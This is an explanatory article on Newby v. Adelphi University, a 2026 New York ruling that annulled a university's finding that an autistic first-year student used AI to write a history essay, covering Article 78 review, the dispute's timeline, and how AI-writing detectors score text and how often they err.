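# Newby v. Adelphi University: the student who overturned a finding of AI plagiarism

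## What was decided, and what a New York court can review

*Newby v. Adelphi University* is a New York lawsuit in which a student overturned his university's finding that he had used artificial intelligence to write a history essay. Orion Newby was in his first year at Adelphi, a private university in Garden City on Long Island, when the university found against him in December 2024. He sued in July 2025 and won on 28 January 2026. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), the New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, annulled his professor's report accusing him (which the ruling calls the Violation) and the university's rejection of his internal appeal (the Denial). Justice Randy Sue Marber also ordered Adelphi to expunge the matter from Newby's academic record and rescinded his penalty, a compulsory plagiarism workshop. The ruling became widely known on 9 February, when a newspaper published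 the report that the Rutgers Bloustein School reproduced in *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026). Justice Marber did not decide who wrote the essay, although CBS News, in *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*, reported that the court had found Newby did not use AI.

The professor had relied in part on an AI detector, software that estimates from a text's wording whether a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, wrote it. In The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit*, plagiarism expert Jonathan Bailey calls such tools "black boxes", unlike traditional plagiarism checks, whose results a person can inspect.

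### The court and the kind of lawsuit

New York's Supreme Court is a trial court that sits throughout the state, not the state's highest court. The New York State Unified Court System's *Court System Outline* shows the Appellate Division, which has four departments, above it and the Court of Appeals at the top. Appeals from Nassau County go to the Second Department. A trial-level ruling like Justice Marber's settles the dispute between the parties, and judges elsewhere may find it persuasive but need not follow it.

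Newby brought an Article 78 proceeding, named after the part of New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules that governs it. The law firm LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student Accused of AI* (2026) describes it as a special proceeding in which a court reviews whether an institution or agency acted arbitrarily, capriciously or contrary to its own rules. Justice Marber considered the facts clear from the papers, so she ruled on written submissions and oral argument, without holding a trial or requiring Adelphi to file a formal answer to the petition.

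*N.Y. Civil Practice Law & Rules Section 7803*, as Public.Law reprints it, limits the questions a judge may consider. The judge may ask whether a body failed to perform a legal duty, acted outside its jurisdiction, broke lawful procedure, made an error of law, acted arbitrarily and capriciously, or abused its discretion, including in its choice of penalty. Where the law required a hearing with evidence, the judge may also ask whether "substantial evidence" supports the outcome. The section does not provide for the judge to decide afresh whether the accused person did it.

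Private universities are subject to review under Article 78, even though it deals mostly with government bodies, because judges had long used the writ of mandamus, an order compelling a body to do its duty, against private corporations as well as public ones. They did so because both kinds of corporation owed their existence to the state. In *Matter of Hansbrough v College of St. Rose* (2022), the Appellate Division, Third Department, repeated the modern version of the argument, which is that a private college that has accepted a charter has become "a quasi-governmental body", and a court can compel it to honor the obligations in its own internal rules as well as those in statutes.

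### The two questions

New York courts have reduced the statute to two questions when they review a private university's disciplinary decisions: whether the university acted arbitrarily and capriciously, and whether it substantially complied with its own rules. Justice Marber took this formulation from *Matter of VanHouten v. Mount St. Mary College* (2016), in which the Appellate Division, Second Department, ruled against a student at a private college who had challenged the outcome of faculty complaints about his disruptive behavior in class.

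Under the definition Justice Marber quoted, a decision is arbitrary and capricious if the decision-maker took it "without sound basis in reason or regard to the facts". This standard is easy for a university to meet. Two sensible committees could reach different conclusions about the same essay, and a judge would have to uphold either one if the evidence rationally supported it. In Newby's case, Justice Marber thought that an email from the professor, written after the finding, had undermined the accusation on which everything else depended.

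The rule about compliance goes back to *Tedeschi v. Wagner College* (1980), in which the New York Court of Appeals held that a university with a published procedure for suspending or expelling students must "substantially" follow it. The judges considered whether this duty rests on a contract between student and college, on the college's resemblance to a club, which cannot expel a member in breach of its own rules, or simply on fairness in a one-sided relationship. They declined to choose between these theories, but the duty still applies.

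"Substantially" allows some departure from the rules. The rules of the State University of New York at Potsdam allowed an interim suspension once the university had served notice of charges. A dean there suspended a first-year student at one in the morning, after a report of a man with a knife in a dormitory basement. The university served the notice later that morning. In *Matter of Schwarzmueller v State Univ. of N.Y. at Potsdam* (2013), the Appellate Division, Third Department, found this close enough, given the need to act at once.

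A court can annul a decision when a university skips a whole stage of its procedure. The State University of New York at New Paltz dismissed a graduate student after supervisors removed her from a clinical placement on its third day. Its policy called for probation first, with a plan and a chance to improve, and she had received neither. In July 2026 the Appellate Division, Third Department, in *Matter of Jane Doe v State University of New York* (2026), annulled the dismissal and ordered her reinstatement. The judges found that even if her performance had been poor enough to count as failing the placement, the university had not taken the steps its policy required. They also found no rational basis for treating her alleged shortcomings as a serious breach of professional standards.

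A student needs to win on only one of the two questions. Justice Marber quoted *Matter of Hyman v Cornell Univ* (2011), in which the Appellate Division, Third Department, wrote that a court will annul a determination if the university has not substantially complied with its guidelines or if the evidence does not rationally support the result. She found against Adelphi on both.

A New York court can also set aside a penalty so excessive that it shocks the court's sense of fairness, though the judge did not rely on that ground here. In *Matter of Mirza v College of Mount St. Vincent* (2025), a college had expelled a trainee physician assistant who wrote a reference for a friend and mistakenly left the initials that denote a certified practitioner under her signature, though the accompanying form identified her as a student. The Appellate Division, First Department, put her back in the program,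 even though she conceded the mistake. A three-hour workshop would be hard to challenge on this ground.

### Why judges defer to universities

New York judges describe their role in university disputes as "restricted", a word Justice Marber quoted from *Maas v Cornell Univ.*, a 1999 Court of Appeals decision. Cornell had disciplined James Maas, a psychology professor, over his behavior toward four students. He sued, arguing that the university's disciplinary handbook amounted to a contract and that Cornell had broken it by not following the procedures. The court dismissed the claim, as the Student Press Law Center reported in *Cornell Univ. professor loses fight for open disciplinary records* (2000). Later courts have read *Maas* as requiring such complaints to be brought under Article 78. *Matter of Monaco v. New York University* (2016) cites it for the rule that a court may review a university's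 academic and administrative decisions only in an Article 78 proceeding.

Courts show this restraint partly because running a university involves "highly specialized professional judgment", a phrase they have repeated since *Maas*, and judges do not think they are better placed to exercise it. They are also concerned about institutional independence, and consider universities well suited to make more or less final decisions about their internal affairs.

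In *Hansbrough*, the Third Department reversed a trial judge who had gone too far in reviewing a college's decision. The College of Saint Rose, a private college in Albany that was short of money, had closed most of its music programs and dismissed tenured professors. The professors persuaded the trial judge that the college had broken the rules in its faculty manual. The Third Department found no breach of procedure and held that the judge should have accepted the college's reading of a clause about which staff to keep. It added that a trial judge should not replace the college's judgment with his own.

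Courts therefore also defer to a university's interpretation of its own rules, at least when that interpretation is reasonable. Hyman, a graduate student whom Cornell had reprimanded for harassing a professor by email, lost partly because the court accepted Cornell's interpretation of its code as neither unreasonable nor irrational. In Newby's case, Adelphi argued that only its Code of Academic Integrity governed plagiarism charges. Justice Marber held that the broader Code of Conduct also applied, without discussing whether the university's narrower reading deserved deference.

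How much a court defers to a university also depends on the kind of decision. In *Tedeschi*, the New York Court of Appeals distinguished academic judgments, such as dismissal for poor grades, from discipline for misconduct. Courts are reluctant to second-guess academic judgments because they rest on a teacher's subjective assessment. They look more closely at discipline, which resembles their own work of deciding what someone did and whether that person deserves punishment. An accusation of AI use has elements of both. Recognizing that a student did not write an essay may take a teacher's experience, but the accusation is of dishonesty, and Justice Marber applied the cases on discipline.

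### Annulling a finding and finding innocence

The judge reviews how a university reached its decision, so the judge can annul it without learning whether it was correct. Suppose a college's handbook promises that a panel of three will hear any charge of cheating in an exam. A student, Dana, copies from her neighbor, and a dean finds her guilty and fails her without convening the panel. Dana sues, and the judge annuls the finding because the college did not give her the panel it had promised. Now suppose the panel does meet, but its only evidence is the seating plan for a different exam. The judge annuls that finding too, even though Dana did copy, because nothing before the panel connected her with any copying.

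The judge would also have upheld a finding against an innocent student if the panel had met and believed a credible witness who was mistaken. Whether a student wins or loses an Article 78 case, the court has not decided whether the student is guilty.

*Tedeschi* is a real case of the first kind. Nancy Jean Tedeschi, a part-time student at Wagner College, repeatedly walked out of her Latin class, tore up her exam booklet, and called her professor over most of two days, threatening to kill herself or to "fix" him. The college suspended her. Its guidelines gave her a right to a hearing before a board of students and faculty, with a final decision by the president, but the college held only informal meetings. The Court of Appeals described her as "properly suspended" under the guidelines but still ordered Wagner to reinstate her for the September 1980 term unless it gave her the hearing first.

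Judge Gabrielli, dissenting, thought the hearing would be "a painful exercise in futility" because nobody seriously disputed what the student had done, and she and her mother had rebuffed earlier attempts to hear their side. The majority answered that if administrators could replace the promised procedure with whatever they thought suitable, the guidelines would become "a meaningless mouthing of words". A board of students and faculty might also see the matter differently from a dean. The dissent has some force when the facts are as plain as they were at Wagner, but much less when they are disputed, as they were at Adelphi, where Newby denied using AI from the start.

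The two students won different remedies. Tedeschi got the right to a hearing, which might well have gone against her. The Supreme Court, Nassau County, ordered the finding against Newby removed from his record and did not send his case back to Adelphi for a new decision. In practice, that puts him where he would have been without the accusation, but the court did not rule that he wrote the essay.

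### Public and private universities

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process, meaning fair procedure before the government imposes a penalty, binds public universities because they are part of the state. In *Schwarzmueller*, the Appellate Division, Third Department, found that a public campus had met this requirement by giving the student written notice of the charges, the name of the witness against him, a chance to present a defense with an adviser's help, and a statement of the findings, the evidence and the penalty. Public universities must also follow their own published rules. Because the law itself required the hearing in *Schwarzmueller*, the court also had to decide whether substantial evidence supported the outcome. The procedural rules published by the New York State Senate provide for the transfer of cases raising that question to the Appellate Division. Newby's case did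 not raise it, so the case stayed with the trial judge.

A private university, by contrast, mainly owes its students the procedures it has promised them. Tedeschi had also claimed a constitutional right to a hearing, and the Court of Appeals agreed that the lower courts had properly dismissed that claim. In *Matter of Fernandez v Columbia Univ*, a student had received notice, an opportunity to be heard and an internal appeal, and Columbia had substantially followed its own rules. The court held that he had no right to more.

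Adelphi had benefited from this rule months before it lost to Newby. In 2021 it dismissed a nursing student, Jesse Pittman, over a series of incidents that spring. He brought an Article 78 proceeding in the same Nassau County court, lost, and appealed. On 30 July 2025, twelve days after Newby filed his petition, the Second Department ruled for the university in *In re Jesse Pittman v. Adelphi University* (2025). The judges repeated that a student at a private university does not have the "full panoply of due process rights", and found that Adelphi had substantially observed the procedures in its Code of Conduct. Justice Marber would later find that Adelphi had not given Newby the protections of that same code, including the right to an adviser of his choice.

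## The essay, the accusation and the rejected appeal, November to December 2024

Orion Newby started at Adelphi in August 2024, hoping to major in history. He joined Bridges to Adelphi, a paid program that gives academic and social support to students who are on the autism spectrum or have related conditions. The New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, noted in its ruling that Newby has a diagnosis of Level 2 autism spectrum disorder, the middle of three levels. His mother, Candace Newby, told the Long Island newspaper Newsday that he had also received treatment since about the age of two for language and auditory processing disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

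These conditions explain why he wrote with so much help. According to Adelphi University, some students in its Bridges program have two support meetings a week and others have ten. Newby also worked with tutors at home. Micah Oelze, the assistant professor who taught his World Civilizations class, knew he was in the program.

### An earlier warning and a zero

Oelze said in the court papers that his syllabus banned ChatGPT and similar tools from the class, even for brainstorming.

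Oelze wrote that Newby was at first a "great student". Oelze's doubts began with a three-paragraph essay that he thought sounded like AI-generated text. He responded by messaging Newby, urging him to give his own take on the subject in his own voice.

On 7 November Newby submitted the essay that led to the lawsuit, a paper on Christianity and Islam that a Bridges tutor had helped him with. Newby says he told his professor that he had worked on it with tutors for 15 to 20 hours (Roth, 2025, *Adelphi student sues university over allegations he used AI to write essay*, for the television station WABC). Oelze gave the paper a zero on 17 November, in part because he thought AI had generated it, according to Newsday's report on the ruling. He and Newby met to discuss it three days later.

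Newby and Oelze also exchanged messages, which Newsday quotes without dates. Newby wrote that he was working with tutors at Adelphi and at home, that he planned to go to the writing center, and that he found it hard to watch his grades fall while he put in longer hours. Oelze replied that he wanted to help Newby succeed in future history classes. According to Newsday, this exchange came before the formal accusation, so Oelze already knew about the tutoring, which was one possible explanation for prose that did not sound like Newby's.

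### The professor's evidence

On Wednesday 20 November Newby and Oelze met in person, Oelze filed the Violation, and Newby sent in his written objections to it.

Oelze filed the Violation with Michael LaCombe, the university's Academic Integrity Officer and an associate professor of history. Oelze reported that he had checked the essay with Turnitin, software many universities use to check for copied text and signs of AI, and that it returned an AI score of 100%. He concluded that the essay had "been produced by artificial intelligence".

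In his later statement to the court, Oelze wrote that this was the highest AI score he had ever seen on Turnitin, but that he had not treated it as "conclusive proof" on its own. Turnitin also tells teachers not to rely on the score alone. According to the LongIsland.com report *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*, the Violation did not explain how the software had arrived at the score, which Oelze could hardly have done because such detectors are so opaque.

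The rest of his case came from reading the essay. He wrote in the Violation that he did not associate its voice with Newby or any other college student. He thought a first-year student would not use phrases such as "apostolic journeys", and he considered the paper as a whole too advanced for one. He also objected that the essay strayed from the focus of the course, lacked details that the assignment required, and referred to works he had not assigned.

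Another historian could have checked the points about content by comparing the essay with the assignment and the reading list. Newby's paper did not fit the task very well, which might earn a poor grade whoever wrote it. The poor fit suggests AI only in combination with the polished prose, because a chatbot without the syllabus tends to produce something fluent and slightly off the subject. A student who read around the topic and had a tutor go over his sentences might do the same. Judging the voice, however, depended on Oelze's knowledge of Newby's earlier work, some of which he already suspected.

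Adelphi defended Oelze's assessment in court, arguing that he had relied on judgment formed by grading thousands of papers over ten years as a full-time professor and had considered the essay's content as well as the score.

Newby's family gave Roth a different account of the software's findings. They said it had found similarities between the essay and material on the web, and that these were just his list of citations. That sounds like Turnitin's check for copied text, which is separate from its AI detector. But the Violation, as the judge quoted it, was based on the AI score, which matching citations would not explain.

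### Two accounts of the Grammarly conversation

Newby and Oelze agree that Oelze asked about Grammarly, a writing tool, at their meeting, but they disagree about what Newby said. In the Violation, Oelze wrote that Newby had told him the essay "was not fabricated by AI, but that he did use grammarly". In his petition to the court, Newby stated that he had denied using it. According to Newsday, he maintained that he had told Oelze about help with grammar from his tutors at Adelphi and at home, and had not said that he used Grammarly.

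Both of them may have reported the conversation honestly. "Grammatical" and "Grammarly" sound alike, and a professor who had just asked about Grammarly could easily have misheard one as the other. Neither the ruling nor Newsday's reports mention a recording or anyone else in the room, and Justice Marber set out both versions without choosing between them.

Even if Oelze heard correctly, it is unclear what Newby would have been admitting. Grammarly became known for correcting spelling and grammar, but the company now also offers a tool that writes and rewrites text on request, an AI detector, and a product called Authorship, which tracks how a student writes a document. A student who says he used Grammarly may mean that it corrected his punctuation or that it wrote his paragraphs. Newsday called Grammarly a "web-based tool" in its first report and a "generative AI program" in its second.

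Adelphi University's current guidance on academic integrity counts "revision tools like Grammarly" as generative AI, so a student whose professor bans generative AI can commit a violation by using one. It also warns faculty that professors vary widely in what they permit, and gives Grammarly as an example. But the guidance dates from after these events, and the line Newsday quoted from Oelze's 2024 syllabus gives ChatGPT as its example. A first-year student could have read that ban without thinking of his grammar checker.

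The ambiguity also leaves the accusation somewhat unclear. In the Violation, Oelze concluded that AI had produced the essay. Justice Marber summarized the charge as the use of generative AI, specifically Grammarly. Roth reported that the professor thought Newby must have used AI to polish the paper. Oelze's syllabus seems to forbid both writing an essay with AI and polishing one with it, but the two charges call for different evidence. Notes and early drafts would be strong evidence against the first but weak evidence against the second. The AI score could not show which applied, since Adelphi now tells its faculty that Turnitin does not distinguish well between text that AI created and text that AI heavily revised.

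### Newby's answer

Newby sent his objections to LaCombe the same day. He called the accusations "completely false", denied using AI to write the essay, and offered to rewrite it. His parents had checked the essay with two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and he wrote that both had put the chance that AI wrote it at 0%.

Between them, Oelze and Newby's parents had put the same essay through three detectors, which gave one score of 100% and two of 0%. The two scores of 0% do not settle whether AI wrote the essay, because a detector can miss AI text as well as flag human text, and a family looking for helpful results could in principle have tried several programs and reported only the best. But the results did show LaCombe that detectors could give this essay opposite scores, which was a reason to look for another kind of evidence.

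The other evidence in Newby's favor was about how he worked. Candace Newby told Newsday that he had filled multiple notebooks with handwritten notes for Oelze's course and had spent hours going over his essays "sentence by sentence" with tutors to improve them. If that is accurate, it offers an innocent explanation for what Oelze noticed, since an essay revised line by line with adults' help may well sound unlike the student and unlike other first-year students. Newby's lawyers similarly argued that Adelphi had failed to consider how his disabilities might have affected the essay's "voice."

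Oelze did not accuse Newby of relying too much on tutors, although heavy tutoring can make it unclear how much of a paper is the student's own work. The tutor who helped with this essay came from Adelphi's own program.

Rewriting the essay, as Newby offered to do, might have been the simplest test available. James Brusseau, a philosophy professor at Pace University who spoke to Newsday about AI accusations in general, said that a falsely accused student who redoes an assignment under a professor's supervision will perform well "and things will be fine". A second essay written in a room with Oelze would have shown whether Newby could write about early Christianity in that vocabulary without a computer, though it would not have proved who wrote the first. Neither the ruling nor Newsday mentions anyone at Adelphi accepting the offer.

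### The Determination and the penalty

LaCombe issued the Determination on 3 December. He wrote that "Oelze has found you responsible" for violating the Code of Academic Integrity and that the university would keep the completed report and the supporting evidence.

LaCombe ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days, which would have been by 2 January 2025. Oelze had recommended the workshop in the Violation, describing it as a three-hour course on avoiding academic integrity problems. The university would put a hold on Newby's registration only if he missed the deadline, and the hold would last until he completed the workshop. Some later accounts made this sound harsher. Roth reported that Newby could not enroll in other classes until he had taken the course.

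LaCombe described the penalty as "nondisciplinary" but warned that a second offense could lead to suspension or expulsion. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi University Sued Over AI Allegation* (2025), a commentary on the lawsuit, said the stakes could barely have been lower, since Newby risked nothing worse than a lower grade average. That is a fair description of the immediate penalty, but his mother was thinking about the next accusation. She told Newsday that it could have happened again and ended in expulsion, which left the family no choice but to sue. Newby had three and a half years of essays ahead of him, and he was likely to write them in much the same way, with tutors, for professors who might use the same software.

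The university's rules support her view of the risk. Under Adelphi University's *Code of Conduct* (2022), the professor who reports a first violation of academic integrity also resolves it, while repeat violations go to the Office of Student Conduct and Community Standards for possible disciplinary action. That office considers all of a student's previous cases when choosing a penalty. One professor's finding, made through the university's lightest procedure, could therefore have counted against Newby in a later case where he faced suspension. The 2022 text appears to have still applied in late 2024. Adelphi University's *Hearing Board and Faculty Advocate Training Module 1 Philosophy* (2025), a set of training slides, gives 1 August 2022 as the effective date of a copy of the code labeled October 2024.

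The rule about first violations also explains the odd wording of the Determination. LaCombe named Oelze, rather than himself or a committee, as the person who had weighed the evidence and found Newby responsible, which matched the code. LaCombe then imposed the workshop himself. Newsday, however, reported that LaCombe had ruled against Newby after reviewing submissions from both the student and the professor.

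LaCombe ended by telling Newby that if he disagreed with the outcome, he could file an appeal with LaCombe, asking for a reversal or modification or adding information to the record. The Code of Conduct instead suggested that students who disagreed with a professor's resolution of a first violation consult the professor's immediate supervisor, such as the department chair. Newby followed LaCombe's instructions.

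### The Oelze email

The next day, 4 December, Oelze wrote to Newby. He had seen the Determination, which had evidently surprised him. He had been "under the impression" that LaCombe's team would consider Newby's file, decide for itself whether Newby was responsible, and then give him access to the workshop. Instead, Oelze wrote, the system seemed to hold a student responsible by default "unless you contest the claim again".

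Each man had attributed the decision to the other. LaCombe had told Newby that Oelze found him responsible, but Oelze believed he had only made a report for others to judge. If Oelze's description was right, nobody had considered both sides' evidence and decided whether Newby had used AI.

Oelze then suggested that Newby send LaCombe a brief reply, "simply reminding him that you disagree, that your essay was not written with AI", and saying that Newby wanted the academic integrity office to continue its own conversations about AI.

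Newby's lawyers later called this email a "disavowal" of the accusation, and the ruling depended on it, but its wording can be read more narrowly. In the passages that Justice Marber quoted, Oelze did not withdraw the Violation or write that he had changed his mind about the essay. He wrote that AI did not write it only when outlining what Newby should tell LaCombe, and the word "reminding" suggests that he was summarizing what Newby had said all along. He also seems to have expected Newby to take the workshop once LaCombe's team had decided. Still, he was helping the student he had accused to contest the accusation, and he objected to a system that took his report as final. He would have had little reason to do either if he had been certain that Newby had cheated.

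### The appeal and the Denial

Newby appealed by email on 5 December. He does not seem to have read Oelze's message as a retraction. He told LaCombe that the professor had "tried to be kind and helpful" but had still made "a big mistake". He wrote that the penalty would harm and punish him for something he had not done.

He also complained about the procedure, citing the Student Bill of Rights in the Code of Conduct. It promises students a fair and impartial process with a meaningful opportunity to be heard, at least one level of appeal, and an adviser of their choice who may accompany them to meetings and hearings. Newby wrote that he had received neither a fair and impartial chance to be heard nor an adviser. In the lawsuit, the parties disputed whether those promises covered a first accusation of plagiarism.

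LaCombe replied on 7 December, two days after the appeal. In the Denial, he wrote that the "group of faculty who reviewed" the Violation had "concluded that Oelze's evidence and reasoning meet our standards of evidence". The report would remain, and Newby still had to attend the workshop.

This was the first sign in the correspondence that anyone besides Oelze and LaCombe had considered the case. Neither the ruling nor Newsday identifies the group's members or gives their number. The group was evidently not the University Hearing Board, which hears formal cases under the Code of Conduct, because that board includes administrators and students as well as faculty. According to Newsday, LaCombe wrote that he had sent the group Newby's appeal request and that its members had "reviewed it carefully". If so, they reviewed it in the two days between the appeal and the Denial. Justice Marber did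 not discuss the group's role and treated LaCombe as having decided the appeal.

It is also unclear what the group reviewed. LaCombe's wording concerns whether Oelze's evidence and reasoning were good enough to support a report, and the group could have decided that without considering what Newby had offered in response. Justice Marber found that LaCombe failed to consider the two detector results in Newby's favor when he issued the Denial.

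LaCombe invited Newby to appeal, Newby sent an appeal, and LaCombe answered it. The family later said that Adelphi never gave Newby the chance to appeal, which is true only in the sense that he did not get a meeting with the people who reviewed his case, and the public parts of the Denial contain no reply to his arguments about an adviser and a fair hearing.

The university had Oelze's report, the Turnitin score and Newby's written objections. The published accounts do not show anyone at Adelphi asking for Newby's drafts, checking the document's version history, reading his notebooks, or taking a statement from the Bridges tutor, who would have been easy to find. Adelphi gave the court several internal memos, emails and sworn statements, which may describe inquiries that neither the judge nor Newsday mentioned. Newby's objections, as the judge and Newsday describe them, do not seem to have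 included drafts or a tutor's statement either. His mother described the notebooks to Newsday about ten months after the Denial.

Plagiarism Today argued that the case should have been easy to prove one way or the other by talking to the tutors and viewing the drafts. The writer conceded that this evidence would not rule out polishing with AI, but thought it would show whether most of the work and information came from Newby. Adelphi now advises accused students to attach drafts, notes and in-class writing to their responses.

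Oelze wrote to Newby again after the Denial, according to Newsday, which gives no date for the message. He said professors "are honestly all struggling to learn how to discern AI use" from the work of students who have "internalized the generic writing style" common on the internet.

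## What the detector scores and the professor's judgment could show

Oelze based his accusation on a Turnitin score of 100% and his own reading of the essay. Newby answered with two scores of 0%. How much this evidence proves depends on what the percentages measure and how often the software or an experienced reader is wrong.

### How a trained detector works

A language model generates text one likely word at a time. People's writing is less predictable, and AI detectors use this difference. The simplest ones measure perplexity, which is low when each word is easy to predict from the words before it, and burstiness, which is how much features such as sentence length vary.

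Turnitin trains a neural network instead. Its engineers collect human and AI-generated texts whose origin they know, and adjust the network until it can tell most of them apart. Turnitin concedes that, because the engineers do not write rules for the network to follow, it cannot always explain an individual result in terms of particular features. Its report highlights the suspect sentences but does not show a professor why the software marked them.

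Three months before Newby submitted his essay, a white paper by Turnitin (2024) set out how the software handled a paper:

1. It takes a window of text about five to ten sentences long and moves it through the paper one sentence at a time, so most sentences appear in several windows.
2. The network gives each window a number from 0 to 1. A number near 1 means that the passage strongly resembles AI writing.
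3. For each sentence, the software takes a weighted average of the numbers for all the windows that contain it.
4. It labels a sentence as AI if that average is above a fixed threshold. The paper's AI score is the percentage of sentences with that label.

The software does not process papers under 300 words. It also withholds scores below 20%, because Turnitin found more false positives among them. The current version leaves out lists, headings and references. Turnitin changed the design in October 2026 to detect more accurately where a paper switches from human to AI writing, but the score is still the percentage of sentences above the threshold.

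### What 100% and 0% mean

Turnitin's percentage is the share of the evaluated text that the software classes as AI, not the probability that AI wrote the essay. If an essay has 40 sentences of ordinary prose and 10 of them cross the threshold, it scores 25%. If all 40 cross it, the essay scores 100%, even if they only just cross it. Oelze's result meant that the software had classed every sentence it evaluated as AI, not that the chance of AI authorship was 100%.

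A score of 100% is not 40 separate findings, because neighboring sentences share most of their windows and the same person's style runs through all of them. If the software misjudges one sentence, it will probably misjudge the next. Turnitin warns that for papers of only a few hundred words the result is mostly "all or nothing", and that a short paper mixing human and AI writing can be scored as entirely AI.

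Other companies use percentages differently. GPTZero, a separate business from ZeroGPT, reports its confidence in a verdict on the whole document and tells users that "100% AI" does not mean AI wrote every sentence. A professor who switched from one product to the other could easily misread the number.

Newby described his two scores of 0%, from Grammarly's detector and ZeroGPT, as the chance of AI authorship. Grammarly, at least, currently describes its score somewhat differently, as an averaged estimate of how much of a document is AI-generated. Its *AI Detector* page explains that the software splits the text into sections and checks each one for patterns typical of AI. A version for organizations, described in Grammarly's *AI Detection API (Beta)*, returns the confidence level and the share of AI text as separate figures.

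The meaning of ZeroGPT's percentage is less clear. ZeroGPT's *Trusted GPT-5, ChatGPT and AI Detector tool* describes a "multi-stage methodology" that uses deep learning on texts from the internet, educational datasets and AI output. *ZeroGPT AI Content Detector Review*, by its competitor GPTZero, treats the percentage as the amount of AI text in a document, while another GPTZero page treats it as the likelihood that the text is AI-generated.

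A small difference between two detectors can produce scores of 100% and 0% for the same essay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both detectors give every sentence a score of 0.6. The one with a threshold of 0.5 reports 100%, and the one with a threshold of 0.7 reports 0%. Developers also train real detectors on different texts and language models, so two detectors can score the same sentence differently. The percentages alone don't show which detector is right.

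### How often detectors are wrong

A detector can wrongly flag human writing (a false positive) or miss AI writing. When developers set the threshold to reduce one error, they increase the other. Turnitin aims to flag fewer than 1% of human-written papers and accepts that it will therefore miss some AI writing.

Turnitin ran its model on 719,877 papers that students had submitted before 2019, when they could not have used today's AI tools. It wrongly labeled about 3,700 of them (0.51%) as AI-generated. The white paper does not give the rate at which human papers score 100%, but that rate cannot be higher than 0.51% and is probably lower, because the mislabeled papers include some that scored well below 100%.

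The model was worse at catching AI writing. It identified 91% of 2,970 papers that AI had written wholly or partly, but only 77% of those by OpenAI's GPT-4 and 78% of AI papers that had gone through paraphrasing software. These figures come from Turnitin's tests of its own product. Turnitin also cites three outside comparisons of detectors, which it says found that its own produced no false positives.

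*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a more recent independent test of other detectors, used 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news, blogs, novels and résumés, and matching versions written by four language models. With the threshold at 0.5, GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages, OriginalityAI 0.1% and Pangram none. RoBERTa, a free open-source detector, flagged 95% of them. Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI passages through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. GPTZero then missed about half or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught most of the rewritten passages.

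The 2026 results are similar. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human-written texts, although a sample that small cannot rule out a true error rate of 1%. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged only 1 of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts. But it classified many AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences, and its miss rate depended strongly on which version of a language model rewrote them.

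The best detectors rarely flag text that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, so not every detector is guesswork. But none of these independent tests included Turnitin, ZeroGPT or Grammarly's detector, and few of the texts resembled a first-year history essay. The high miss rates also weaken the evidence on Newby's side, because when a developer sets a detector to avoid false accusations, a result that clears a text proves less than one that flags a text.

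Companies often advertise a single accuracy figure, which doesn't show how often a detector flags human writing and how often it misses AI writing. According to its competitor GPTZero, ZeroGPT has claimed accuracy of "up to 98%". Turnitin explains in its white paper that it avoids this measure because, if 99 of 100 papers are human-written, a program that labels every paper human-written is 99% accurate but detects no AI writing.

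In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action over such a claim by Workado, which had advertised its AI detector as over 98% accurate for all types of text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the model behind the detector correctly classified non-academic AI-generated text only about 53% of the time.

Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order by three votes to none, on 28 August 2025 according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order bars the company from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. The case has limited bearing on Turnitin. The FTC alleged that Workado's model was tuned only for academic writing while customers were using it on marketing text, so the 53% figure does not describe its performance on essays. But buyers of any detector should ask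 what kind of writing the developer tested it on.

### Non-native, autistic and tutored writers

A low average error rate can hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose 1% of the students in Turnitin's test belonged to a group whose papers the detector wrongly flagged 10% of the time. That group would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the overall rate.

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in people writing English as a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged more than half of these essays as AI-written but made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. This was probably because writers with a limited vocabulary produce more predictable text, which those early detectors treated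 as a sign of AI.

Later tests of other detectors have not found the same gap. Turnitin's white paper reports false positive rates of 0.86% for English learners and 0.87% for native speakers on about 9,000 texts. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and Goel used GPTZero to check the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's program. GPTZero flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before students had access to ChatGPT, and they found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often. The 2023 result describes an earlier generation of software and does not establish the error rate of a current detector.

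None of these tests compared autistic writers with others, or students with language disorders with students without them. Findings about second-language writers cannot be assumed to apply to these groups, who may write differently. Turnitin says that false positives can occur in text that varies little in structure, repeats itself, or paraphrases without developing new ideas. A student who tends to write this way may be at greater risk of a false positive. Newby's diagnosis alone does not establish that he writes like this, so it cannot show that the 100% score was wrong.

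The effect of tutoring is also uncertain. A tutor who goes over an essay sentence by sentence may remove the odd word choices and uneven rhythm that mark a text as human, but the tutor's replacements are also written by a person. Turnitin's large test probably included some tutored papers, but the company did not measure them separately.

More is known about software that corrects or rewrites text. Turnitin says that in its tests the detector usually did not flag Grammarly's changes to spelling, grammar and punctuation, but that it will probably flag text from Grammarly's generative features. But the University of Liverpool's *Guidance for using AI detection tool in Turnitin*, written for an early version of the detector, told staff that internal testing had shown it would detect text written with Grammarly and QuillBot, a paraphrasing program. It also told them that some students use such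 tools as an accommodation for a disability.

Grammarly warns that its detector will probably flag text that its AI tools have rewritten. If that was already true in 2024, Newby's 0% score from that detector was some evidence against the suspicion that he had used Grammarly to rewrite the essay rather than just correct it.

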